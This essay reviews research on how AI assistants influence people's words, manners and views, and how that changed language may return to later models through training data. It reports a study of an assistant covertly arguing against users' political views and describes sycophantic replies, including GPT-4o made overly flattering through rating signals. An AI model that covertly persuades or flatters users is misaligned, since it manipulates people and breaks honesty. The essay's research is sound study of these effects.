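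An experiment on political persuasion provides some evidence about how well short-term effects survive in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use a general-purpose assistant they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version was used for eight weeks and raised its arguments only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants kept the normal assistant, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

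| Effect on views of basic income | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a 5-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert arguments may have lowered support for the payment by as much as 1.6 percentage points or raised it by as much as 3.7, so the one-point shift could be due to chance. The effect on the full set of three questions was clearer but still very small.

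One reason is that the assistant rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people assigned to this version never encountered the subject. This was despite the researchers paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week and adding economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter an argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

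Velez and colleagues also asked one of the questions every week during the treatment and found no clear upward trend in the effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the arguments went on to hear more of them, but their views did not change more. The effect appeared larger among people who had discussed a suitable topic within a day of the final survey (0.099 standard deviations) than among those who had done so within a week (0.059). This could mean that the effect faded within days, although people were not randomly assigned to these groups.

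Eight weeks with an assistant could affect people's speech more than their opinions. A model's style is present in every reply, while an argument about basic income can appear only when the subject comes up. People also have reasons to resist an argument against something they believe, but few have a reason to keep saying "cup" instead of "mug". Some effects of AI on how people work may also last after they stop using it. Gu and colleagues cite research in which people's creative ideas remained unusually similar after they lost access to an AI tool.

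The experiment is still a reason to be cautious about laboratory results. In the game with "mug" and "cup", every participant encountered the chatbot's words repeatedly within a few minutes. In a month of conversations at home, a person and an assistant might never mention a mug. If exposure matters as much for words as it did for these arguments, everyday use should have little effect on rare words and more on features of nearly every reply, such as sentence patterns or praise for the user's question. However, the experiments on lasting word choice have mostly tested particular words.

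Researchers could use the same kind of platform to study manners. They could randomly assign people an assistant that praises their ideas or one that doesn't, then record how those people later respond to a colleague's proposal.

### People who hear a chatbot in their own speech

In the autumn of 2026, some professionals said they had already changed in this way. Tech Times UK's *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026) recounts interviews from a *Wall Street Journal* report. Sara Wimmercranz, an investor in Stockholm, noticed that she had opened a meeting by calling it not just a morning catch-up but a reset, a form of contrast chatbots often use. She also found herself calling people "brilliant", which she considers unusual in Sweden. Will Barnett, who runs recruitment for a start-up near San Francisco, now edits messages he wrote himself because they sound like AI.

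Allie K. Miller, an AI consultant in New York, said company founders had told her they had started using "cave man speak", the clipped style they use to instruct AI, in everyday speech. They caught themselves saying things like "Why no bullets?" In Miller's own meetings, people often interrupt a rambling colleague to ask what the goal is. She said this speeds up the conversation and helps the AI that is taking notes.

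The two kinds of change have different sources. Wimmercranz may have picked up the habit of giving compliments from a chatbot's replies, while the founders may have carried over a style they use to address a chatbot. The second is close to what Gu and colleagues mean by norm leakage. One person could also do both, for example by praising a colleague's plan extravagantly and then asking for it in bullet points.

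These accounts are limited as evidence because the journalists were looking for people with a story to tell. Most of the people quoted also work in technology, where colleagues use AI heavily and talk about its style. Tech Times UK describes one San Francisco company that tallies employees' robotic phrases on a whiteboard. People said "it's not this, it's that" long before ChatGPT, and now that the phrase is associated with AI, they may notice it more often without saying it more often.

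Users' impressions of a chatbot's influence can also differ from its measured effect. In the experiment with "mug" and "cup", only 3 per cent of participants reported noticing the chatbot's pattern, although it had a large effect on what they said. In the experiment on basic income, people with the covertly persuasive assistant were somewhat more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, yet their views barely changed. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but their scores for social health were no different.

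The habits people report may not be the ones that have changed most. People can stop using a phrase once they notice it, as Barnett does when he edits his messages. Someone who has picked up a less conspicuous habit, or become slightly harsher in judging others' work, would not know to report it. Old recordings and messages would show such changes more reliably than memory. If Wimmercranz's meetings from 2021 contained as many contrasts and compliments as her recent ones, AI would be an unlikely explanation for them.

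Surveys are more useful for showing how many people might be affected. Kirk and colleagues surveyed their UK participants before the experiment and found that 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Many more people use assistants for work, where the clipped style Miller describes would be more common than attachment.

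### Children and teenagers

Companion use is more common among young people. According to a national survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, about three-quarters of US teenagers have used an AI companion, and more than half use one at least a few times a month. But the Character.AI study only included people aged 18 or over, and the experiments on warmth and covert argument also recruited adults.

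There is very little long-term evidence on how chatbots affect the way children talk to other people. In June 2024, Nautilus' *When Kids Talk to Machines* reported that most research with children had used simple voice assistants or scripted robots, and almost none had used systems built on large language models. In 2026, Gu and colleagues still listed differences between stages of development as a priority for future research. The study in which children learned to say "bungo" consisted of one session and a single test at home.

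Some short studies have found benefits for learning. Children aged three to six understood a story as well when a bot asked them questions about it as when a person did, and better than when they simply listened. In another study, children aged four to eight learned mathematical ideas from a storytelling chatbot about as well as from a person. In both studies, the children talked more with the person. The people followed a script or had learned to imitate the AI, so they left out much of what a parent would normally do, such as relating the story to the child's own life.

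Children might be more open to a chatbot's influence than adults because they are still learning words and manners. But they are selective about whom they learn from. Nautilus describes experiments in which children were less willing to accept a new word from someone who had called an apple a dog, and more willing to learn from a familiar teacher. In one study, young children followed a robot's gaze to an object but did not learn the name the robot gave it. They might learn much more readily from a fluent assistant they have talked to every day for years. Only studies that follow children for that long could show what they learn from it about talking to other people.

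## Whether changed human language returns to the models through training data

If people pick up a chatbot's words and manners, they may pass them on to later models, because developers train new models on what people write. These habits could then grow stronger with each round of training and use. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026), a theoretical paper on how language models affect language change, treats this feedback as a possible later development and leaves its outcome open.

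A feedback loop exists only if the changed language gets into training data and then changes how a later model behaves. It could get in by four routes: web pages written by models, writing and speech by people influenced by models, chat logs that companies may train on, and users' ratings of the replies they receive. Researchers have measured AI-written web pages far better than the other three.

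### Web pages that models wrote

In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) searched for AI-written text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use for training. They ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026.

In July 2026, 10 per cent of the pages in the archive showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Many of the pages are older than ChatGPT, and the share was 35 per cent among pages dated after its release.

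The lower figure is safer. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random sample. The detector also flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably by mistake. It agreed with the same company's commercial detector on 96 per cent of the pages both checked.

In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged as AI text 9.4 per cent of pages on .com addresses, 4.6 per cent on .org, and about 1 per cent on .edu and .gov. A developer that favoured university and government pages would therefore include much less AI text in its training data.

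The writing habits on these pages also changed over time. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, 27 words and phrases typical of AI rose from 11.9 to 25.7 uses per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2024, then stayed at about that level. Em dashes rose later, from 4.6 per 10,000 words in the second half of 2024 to 11.2 in the first half of 2026. Training data drawn from recent pages would therefore contain a different mix of habits from data drawn from 2023 pages.

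Bestvater and colleagues counted web pages, but developers train models on a selection from the web, after removing duplicates and filtering for quality. The share of AI text that reaches a new model therefore has to be inferred. A later model could also learn "delve" directly from AI-written pages, even if nobody had picked the word up.

### What people write and say themselves

The podcast studies and the experiment with "mug" and "cup" provide evidence that people use a chatbot's words without its help. The claim that these words then reach a training set in meaningful numbers is an inference.

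An essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the historian Ada Palmer, *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that changes in everyday speech return to the models. Models learn from written text and from scripted speech in films and television, and have very little access to the unscripted conversations that make up most human speech. Schneier and Palmer mention a start-up that offers to pay people for recordings of their phone calls, but consider it a niche idea and expect anything larger to raise serious privacy concerns.

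Schneier and Palmer mainly worry that a selective record of human language gives models a distorted picture of people. For example, Cicero wrote about 10 per cent of surviving Latin, but his work contains 70 per cent of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic", which makes ancient Romans in general seem more devoted to their republic than they may have been. Schneier and Palmer also think that AI-written text in the training data already creates a feedback loop.

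Podcasts and recorded talks are an exception to their point, because they are public and quick to transcribe. Yakura and colleagues needed about two minutes on one processor for each hour of audio. At that speed, a developer with a thousand processors could transcribe all 737,083 hours of their podcasts in about a day. Their study doesn't show whether any developer has done so.

Even when people's changed speech enters the training data, AI-written text may far outweigh it. Suppose that people's use of "delve" rises from 2.9 to 4.2 times per million words, as in the earlier estimate for science and technology podcasts, and that a tenth of the training text comes from a model that uses the word 100 times per million (an invented figure). The AI text then adds about 10 uses per million words, while the change in people's own language adds about one.

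Human language that chatbots have changed is harder to filter out of training data than text written by a model. A developer can run a detector over web pages and drop the ones a model wrote, but a sentence that a person wrote using a word they learned from a chatbot is still human writing.

### Logs of chats

A developer could see directly from chat logs how people address machines. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, assume that OpenAI trained successive versions of its GPT models on recent user data. They did not have OpenAI's training records, and they acknowledge that the company may not have used the WildChat conversations they studied.

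It is also unclear what a model would learn from such logs. Developers commonly train an assistant to produce the reply and treat the user's message as context. A model trained this way on thousands of messages like "translate song" would not become curt itself, but it might get better at inferring what curt users want. Those users would then have even less reason to write full sentences, creating a feedback loop in which people write more tersely and models get better at interpreting them. Šekrst and Karlić found that requests became less explicit between 2023 and 2025, which fits the change in users' behavior, but they had no evidence about training.

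Logs also contain the model's replies, which repeat many of the user's words. If a developer trained on those replies, some of the vocabulary that appeared to be the model's would have come from its users.

### Ratings that reward compliant manners

Ratings could return a manner of speaking to the models without anyone writing it down. During post-training, developers adjust a model towards replies that people rate highly. Gu and colleagues cite research linking this process to sycophancy. If raters consistently prefer agreeable replies, a model learns to reassure people and avoid open disagreement. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies more highly.

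Gu and colleagues propose a loop in which users who have grown used to giving blunt commands also reward deference, which encourages more of it in the next model. The preference for agreeable replies is documented, but the rest is a hypothesis. People may have liked agreement just as much before they ever used a chatbot. If so, their ratings would push every new model toward agreement even if the users themselves had not changed.

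Researchers could test for a feedback loop by randomly assigning people to use either a deferential or a more candid assistant for several weeks, then asking everyone to rate the same pairs of replies. If people who had used the deferential assistant rated deferential replies higher than the others did, using one model would be changing the feedback people give the next.

This route could also work faster than the others. A word has to spread through a lot of text before it affects what a new model learns, whereas a small shift in ratings could affect every reply. Qiu and colleagues point out that current training methods treat people's feedback as something the model cannot influence.

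### Model collapse and the value of human text

Researchers worried about models learning from other models before they considered changes in people's own language. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate over successive generations when developers train each one on text generated by earlier models. They called this model collapse.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, explains the underlying process with simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. Suppose a word makes up a share *p* of the text, and a model generates *M* words for its successor to learn from. The chance that the word doesn't appear at all is

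(1 − p)^M

A word that occurs three times in a million words has about a 5 per cent chance of being absent from a million generated words. If the next model learns only from that text, it will never produce the word, and neither will any model after it. With ten million generated words, the chance that the word is absent is practically zero. Ordinary words are therefore safe in very large collections of text, and Riis expects distinctive phrases to disappear before single words do.

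Riis trained a small model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, then retrained it on its own output for ten generations. Rare three-word sequences disappeared, so the model had to choose words based on less of the preceding text, and its prose became more generic.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied to Shumailov and colleagues the same year, arguing that developers can avoid collapse if they keep the original human data and add synthetic text to it instead of replacing it. A rare word then stays in the training set no matter how often the models omit it. Riis cites further work in which checking or correcting synthetic text also made a large difference.

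Riis separates this random loss, which he calls drift, from selection, meaning the choices about what gets published. Under drift, a word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, so drift can't explain why a favourite word like "delve" would keep rising, but selection can. In Riis's analysis, text becomes shallow if publication passes on whatever the models tend to produce, but it keeps a richer structure if publication rewards quality, correctness or novelty. These results are proofs about much simpler systems than ChatGPT.

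*Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) suggests that post-training can worsen the loss of uncommon language. It cites a comparison in which training models to follow instructions increased the variety of their words but reduced the variety of their grammar and meaning. Researchers who measure only the variety of words could miss this loss.

Yakura and colleagues think their podcast results weaken the case for relying on human data. Gerstgrasser's solution uses human language to keep models from drifting, which depends on models not affecting that language. If people now say "meticulous" more often because of ChatGPT, new human text is no longer independent of the models and can't serve that purpose.

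This is right in principle, but the change in human language is small, and it doesn't affect text from before November 2022. Developers can keep using that older text, although it will become a poorer guide to current usage. New human text can still prevent collapse in Shumailov's sense, because people go on using the rare words and odd phrases that models tend to lose, and Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in the words ChatGPT underuses. But new text is a less reliable guide to how often people would use the words ChatGPT favours if ChatGPT didn't exist.

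### Why one hub outweighs one committed speaker

Influence between people and models is also lopsided, because very many people talk to a few systems. In the simulation by Yakura and colleagues described earlier, a word spread much further from a hub that always used it than from a speaker with six contacts who also always used it.

This follows from the settings, in which a randomly chosen speaker copies the preference of a random contact at each step. In one step out of 200, the speaker instead returns to the starting odds, a 10 per cent chance of preferring the word.

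A hub linked to 10 per cent of the 2,000 speakers has 200 listeners, each of whom copies it about one time in seven. In about 1.4 per cent of all steps in the simulation, a speaker copies the hub directly, compared with 0.5 per cent in which a speaker returns to the starting odds. The stubborn speaker has six listeners, who copy that person in only about 0.05 per cent of steps, so the return to the starting odds easily outweighs that person's influence.

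The hub doesn't have to be a machine, since a popular broadcaster with the same number of listeners would have the same effect. The hub never learns from the speakers, so the simulation covers only the influence of models on people. It can't show what happens when people's changed language returns to the models as training data.

### A worked example of the full loop

A simple calculation with invented numbers can add the return journey. Let *h* be the share of people who say "mug" instead of "cup", and *m* the share of models' replies that do. In each round, people move part of the way towards the models:

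new h = h + a(m − h)

Developers then train a new model, which keeps some of the old model's habits and learns the rest from people:

new m = wm + (1 − w)h + b

Here *w* is the weight of the old model's habits, and *b* is an extra push from post-training, for example because raters prefer replies with "mug". In this example, 10 per cent of people and 50 per cent of replies use "mug" at first, *a* is 0.05 and *w* is 0.4. The table shows the results without a push and with a push of 0.05 in every round.

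| Round | People, no push | Models, no push | People, repeated push | Models, repeated push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 26.0% | 12.0% | 31.0% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 13.3% | 14.4% | 22.3% |
| 50 | 13.1% | 13.1% | 31.7% | 39.4% |
| 100 | 13.1% | 13.1% | 50.9% | 58.6% |

Without a push, people move slightly towards the models, the models move a long way towards people, and both settle at about 13 per cent. The gap between them shrinks to 35 per cent (*w* minus *a*) of its previous size in each round, so little is left after five rounds.

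If the push is repeated every round, the gap between the model and people settles at about 7.7 percentage points (0.05 ÷ 0.65), where each push adds as much as the round removes. Because the model stays ahead, people keep moving towards it, and their use of "mug" rises by about 0.4 points a round until it nears its ceiling. The loop alone does not keep amplifying a change, but a push that developers or raters repeat every round can greatly shift both the model's usage and people's.

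Learning from people limits how far models can shift human language towards their own. If models never learned from people and kept saying "mug" in 50 per cent of replies, people would eventually reach 50 per cent too.

Old text limits the increase more strongly. Suppose half of what each new model learns from people comes from writing that predates chatbots, where the share stays at 10 per cent. Even with the same repeated push, the share in people's and models' language then settles at about 27 per cent instead of continuing to climb. Gerstgrasser and colleagues rely on this stabilizing effect of old text, and it still works in this example even though living speakers have changed.

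Developers can also make models use a word less, as the fall of "delve" in newer models suggests. If *b* were negative, models would use a word less than people do, and people would gradually use it less too.

Real speakers are less passive than the example assumes. Han points out that as a word spreads, people may come to recognise it as AI language and avoid it. In the example, *a* would turn negative, and people's language would move away from that of the models. People might also never adopt a word because they are attached to an alternative. The example therefore fits inconspicuous words like "mug" better than notorious ones like "delve".

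### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues study a similar loop in beliefs. Their lock-in hypothesis is that models learn people's opinions, strengthen them by repeating them with apparent authority, and then learn the strengthened opinions from people. This loop would continue until a population became confident in a false belief that is hard to correct.

In the mathematical model, the cause is double counting. A user tells the AI something they are fairly sure of, and the AI takes this into account. The user then hears the same view from the AI and treats it as independent confirmation. The AI learns from the user's greater confidence, and the cycle repeats.

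Whether this runs away depends on how much the two sides trust each other. For one AI and *N* − 1 users, false beliefs become locked in when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough. In numerical tests, beliefs converged on the truth when the product was 0.9 and on a false value in every run when it was 1.1.

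Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each opinion less weight as the group grows, so the threshold may be harder to pass with millions of users than it looks. The result also depends on users not realising that the AI has learned from them. Fact-checking would also counteract lock-in, as would abilities that a model gains from sources other than people's opinions.

They also simulated the process in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions on a disputed question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions and reported the summary back to them. On all four questions tested, the simulated people ended up close together near one extreme. Since the same model played everyone, this may partly reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano responds to an authority. The simulated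 people also never encountered new evidence.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the chats and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They measured diversity by how far apart concepts picked at random from users' messages lie on the tree. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion.

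Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested whether the trend changed abruptly on the three dates when the site switched to an updated model. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards each time. In a separate analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users, all six estimates of the updates' effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

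Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Even if the model updates caused them, that would not establish a feedback loop through training data. A new version may answer differently for reasons unrelated to what earlier users wrote, and users may change what they ask in response. Another limitation is that the study measured the variety of ideas in people's messages rather than the variety of their wording. People could discuss fewer ideas in more varied words, or the reverse.

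### Whether anyone has followed a habit all the way round

*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) simulates people's thinking, data quality and model ability as three linked quantities. As people rely more on AI, the simulated system can tip into a state with little diversity. The simulation shows that this collapse follows from certain assumptions, but not whether real people and models meet them.

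*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) reports an experiment in which people played a communication game with language models using an invented language. The resulting languages were more like those that people create with each other than like those that models create with each other. The models evidently adapted to people's strong preferences, which is consistent with the logs in which ChatGPT mirrored its users more than they mirrored it. But the models adapted through repeated use of the language in a game, and people may care less about the choice between "mug" and "cup" than about whether a language is easy to learn.

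None of these studies traces a word or manner from a model to its users, then into training data and a later model. The experiment with "mug" and "cup" traces the effect only as far as the users, and the podcast studies only as far as public speech. The simulations cover the whole loop, but they assume how each step works.

Han suggests using updates to existing models as a partial test. If a new version suddenly uses a word much more or less, people's use should follow after a delay and change most among those with the most exposure. If people's use regularly changed first, the models would probably be following them.

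Testing the whole loop would need a developer's help. The developer could have its assistant favour "mug" in some randomly chosen towns and "cup" in others for a year, while researchers collected text that residents wrote without AI. They would then train two small models from scratch, identical except that one was trained on text from the "mug" towns and the other on text from the "cup" towns. If the first model used "mug" more often, the assistant's word choice would have returned through people's own language. Training a second pair with the towns' AI-written pages added would show how much more of the effect returns when AI text also enters the training data directly.

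## What the evidence implies for the character of an assistant

Developers influence what users pick up from an assistant because they choose its character, meaning its stable manner and values. They decide how warm and formal it is, how it responds to rudeness and how readily it disagrees. The experiments on words, manners and advice are relevant to these choices, although most were not designed to compare different characters.

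Some developers publish descriptions of the character they want their assistants to have. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls the company's Model Spec a public description of "how we want our models to behave". In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's equivalent for Claude is a constitution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

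Any effect an assistant has on its users comes from how it behaves, which does not always match the character its developer has published. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

### One voice for everyone or many voices

An assistant that talks to everyone the same way pushes all its users in the same direction, which could make their language more alike. One way of talking also suits some people better than others. Knoeferle and colleagues describe research in which older adults had more trouble than younger ones working out unfamiliar words from context. In another experiment, people listening to a second language were slower to anticipate what a speaker would mention next. An assistant that adjusted its wording could spare such users some effort. Adapting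 could also preserve variety in how people speak, because someone who writes "cup" and reads "cup" in the reply has no new word to pick up.

The main argument against an assistant adapting to how its user speaks is that it may also adapt to their views. Knoeferle and colleagues warn of echo chambers, in which a personalised model reinforces its user's existing views. An assistant can use someone's dialect and still tell them they are wrong, but a developer that adjusts a model to whatever each user likes best could end up matching their opinions as well as their vocabulary.

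Adapting to a user's style can also fail to achieve its purpose. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 US adults chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. One version kept a friendly, moderately formal style. Before each reply, the other version analysed the pronouns, articles and similar small words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction, for example to adopt a casual and social tone.

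Users of the fixed version were more satisfied (*d* = 0.35) and found the chatbot more personal and humanlike. They even rated it higher for adapting to the way they talked, at 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.74 for the version designed to adapt. Brandt and Wang suspect that the adaptive chatbot's style varied so much between replies that it seemed to keep breaking character.

However, the adaptive version did not reliably match its users' style more closely on average, although similarity declined during conversations with the fixed version and held up better with the adaptive one. The experiment is therefore evidence against one method of adapting, in which the style can change with every reply, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot that gradually learns how a user likes to be addressed. Brandt and Wang also compared the two styles on seven main outcomes, and none of the three significant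 differences would remain significant after a strict correction for testing so many. The smallest p-value was 0.009, and the corrected threshold would be about 0.007.

Brandt and Wang recommend giving users visible control over personalisation, based on an experiment in which some people chose the chatbot's picture. Those who described an avatar for a program to draw felt more rapport with the chatbot than those who picked a ready-made one (3.96 compared with 3.53 out of 5). But neither group differed reliably from people whose chatbot had no picture, and no one could choose how the chatbot wrote.

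Knoeferle and colleagues also suggest letting users decide how much a model adapts to them. A learner of German might want a teacher that keeps to standard German even when the learner makes mistakes, while someone looking for company might prefer a partner that talks as they do. A system that adapts automatically could easily get this wrong by treating the learner's mistakes as a style to match.

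The updated Spec includes guidance on using past chats and memories. In Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, and should work the information in "silently or naturally" where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but people can't easily reject an adaptation they haven't noticed. That is a more serious problem when the assistant gradually takes on a user's way of talking or opinions than when it remembers that they are vegetarian.

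Developers could keep an assistant's manner steady and vary its vocabulary, a middle course between one fixed voice and a different personality for everyone. The assistant would use the user's own word when it fits and alternate between equally good synonyms when it doesn't, so no single word would gain much of an advantage across the population. Sentence patterns and habits such as opening with praise would be harder to vary because they appear in replies on every subject.

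### Responding to curt and rude users

If a user types "translate this, you useless machine", the assistant could translate the text and ignore the insult, translate it and calmly object, or refuse until the user asks civilly. If a user says "please", it could respond as usual or thank them for asking nicely.

Gu and colleagues propose that assistants set some limits. Under their proposal, an assistant would respond to blunt commands neutrally and without subservience, and to demeaning or exploitative requests with calm assertiveness instead of silent compliance. It would tell users when a request crosses the line into incivility, and stay respectful throughout without flattery or indiscriminate praise. It would also make clear that it is a machine, especially when it displays emotion or hands the conversation over to a human.

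Gu and colleagues propose these measures to protect how people habitually treat each other. They don't think politeness towards AI is valuable in itself. They say researchers still need to test the measures, which might reduce norm leakage, increase it or have unintended effects.

Harrell and Traeger's cooperation games give some indirect support to the idea that a partner doesn't have to put up with everything to encourage good behaviour towards others. A tit-for-tat partner improved people's later cooperation at least as much as one that always cooperated. But losing money in a game is a much stronger deterrent than a remark from a chatbot.

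In the caption experiments by Tey and colleagues, people judged a stranger more harshly even though they had not been reliably less polite to the supposed AI, so getting users to say "please" might address the wrong problem.

The number of conversations a policy would affect also matters. In the Claude conversations that Shao and colleagues classified, users were usually blunt but hardly ever rude. An assistant that insisted on courtesy would therefore interrupt most of its users, many of whom meant no disrespect, while one that objected only to insults would rarely need to say anything. Knoeferle and colleagues describe a study of older people using a spoken dialogue system, in which some users chatted to it as if it were human and others gave short commands, which suited the system better. People who learned to be brief because a machine worked best that way haven't necessarily become less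 considerate.

If norm leakage comes mostly from ordinary bluntness, objecting to insults would do little to prevent it. Gu and colleagues' advice on blunt commands would be more relevant, although the change they recommend is small. Given the message "translate song", a non-subservient assistant would still translate the song, but it wouldn't apologise for the wait or call the song a wonderful choice.

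Designers have tried rewarding courtesy in products for children. Parents worried that the abrupt way people talk to Alexa would affect how their children spoke to others. Amazon's Echo Dot Kids responded to "please" with a phrase such as "thanks for asking so nicely", according to GeekWire, and Google Assistant's Pretty Please feature did much the same.

The "bungo" experiment is relevant to these features but did not test them. Few of the children used the word with an unfamiliar researcher, which is reassuring for parents who worry about bad habits. But if children don't use with strangers what they learn from a device, they might also say "please" only to the device. Courtesy has an advantage over "bungo" because parents and teachers already expect it everywhere, so the device would only add practice.

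In a fair test, researchers would switch the feature on for a randomly chosen half of a group of families. Some weeks later, they would count how often the children said "please" to an adult with no device in the room. They should repeat the count after switching the feature off, in case the children were only saying the word for the praise.

Hiniker told GeekWire that children can pick up habits from assistants, but that many factors determine how a child treats other people. She and her colleagues noticed how eager the children were to try their new word on their parents. Designers could use this eagerness by giving children things to say or ask at home, so that they practise with people as well as the device.

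### Warmth and resemblance to a person

An assistant can be warm without seeming more human. In the embassy experiment, Derner and colleagues asked users whether the conversation had felt natural and humanlike. Users of the friendly chatbot were more satisfied with the communication overall than users of the direct one, but the two groups' answers to this question did not differ significantly. One question is a crude measure, but developers apparently have some freedom to adjust an assistant's warmth without changing how human it seems.

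The friendly chatbot's users also found the embassy more often, but its warm tone may have mattered less than the extra help it gave. It repeated its instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes commented on landmarks. Another 158 people followed written step-by-step directions without any chatbot, and they did best. For a task this simple, an assistant's personality may only add to what people have to read.

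Warmth has drawbacks for people who use an assistant for company. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in AI companionship, though their social lives did not detectably suffer. A developer could reasonably accept these effects in an assistant people use mostly for work and be more careful with one it markets as a friend.

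The conflicting findings on humanlike machines matter less for design than for theory. An honest developer can't pass its assistant off as a person, so the remaining choice is whether the assistant should seem to have feelings. Kim and McGill's experiments come closest to testing that choice, although the participants didn't talk to a machine.

Kim and McGill found that machines that seemed to have feelings lowered people's view of humans, but that the effect reversed when a robot had plainly inhuman abilities. This gives some support to another suggestion from Gu and colleagues, that assistants be given voices, interaction styles or visual designs that are deliberately unlike a human's. Such designs might help users have separate expectations of machines and people. A friendly assistant could still remind people that it isn't human, for instance by mentioning that it has just read four hundred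 pages in a few seconds.

Lazebnik and colleagues found that people stayed polite for longer to an AI with a human face. If an obviously artificial design makes users curter, and that curtness carries over to other people, the design could cause the harm it was supposed to prevent. A steady character may also seem more human whatever its designers intend, as the fixed chatbot did in Brandt and Wang's experiment. Users may therefore like an assistant's consistency partly for the same reason that they see it as a person.

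OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the spec, gave the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The October 2026 revision removed most guidance on style, and Mowshowitz notes that it also removed passages on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity. He thinks cutting those passages was a mistake because loving humanity is not a matter of style.

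His objection affects which evidence is relevant. If warmth is a style, a developer can set it by looking at user satisfaction and task success. If it is a form of concern for people, it should also show in how the assistant talks about someone who is absent, such as a flatmate the user is complaining about. Satisfaction scores wouldn't measure that, because they come only from the user.

### How readily to disagree

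Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the sycophantic models, so a developer that follows users' preferences will tend to produce one.

*SpecEval* (2025) reports that OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic in an April 2025 update, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI already had guidance against such behaviour. An earlier version of its Model Spec said models should act like "a firm sounding board", not a sponge that "doles out praise", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. The ratings evidently influenced the model more than the written guidance did.

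There are reasons besides commercial ones for an assistant to agree with users. A chatbot hears one side of a dispute and can't question the other person. Someone whose manager bullies them may describe the situation badly, and an assistant that urged them to see the manager's point of view could make things worse. People also sometimes want comfort rather than a judgment about who is right.

People who discussed a real conflict with a less sycophantic version of the AI were somewhat more willing to repair the relationship than people who used a sycophantic version. But being more willing to apologise isn't always an improvement. In the imagined disputes, users of the Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so a candid reply was probably also correct. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became more willing to apologise may have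 done nothing wrong.

An assistant can avoid flattery without passing judgement. Sycophantic replies tended to leave out the other person's view, so if a user describes a dispute with a flatmate, the assistant could ask how the flatmate might describe it and leave the user to decide what to do. This would be useful whether or not the user was in the right.

OpenAI's current Spec recommends something similar. A passage Mowshowitz quotes gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can "surface these considerations and help the user reflect", but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. According to Constantin, the Spec also tells the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear, though it can take a side when someone asks it to.

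Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and offer little guidance for difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, because most people have sent one and regretted it. It would be harder to advise someone who has thought for a week about a hurtful but accurate letter to a parent and now wants help with the wording.

A developer can keep an assistant friendly while making it more candid about users' quarrels, because warmth made little difference to the effect of sycophantic replies.

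Knoeferle and colleagues suggest that users could choose between a sparring partner and an ally for discussing social and political issues. The same choice might work for personal disputes, but someone in the middle of an argument will probably choose the ally. More people might ask for an assistant that challenged them if they chose in advance, when they were calm.

### People outside the conversation

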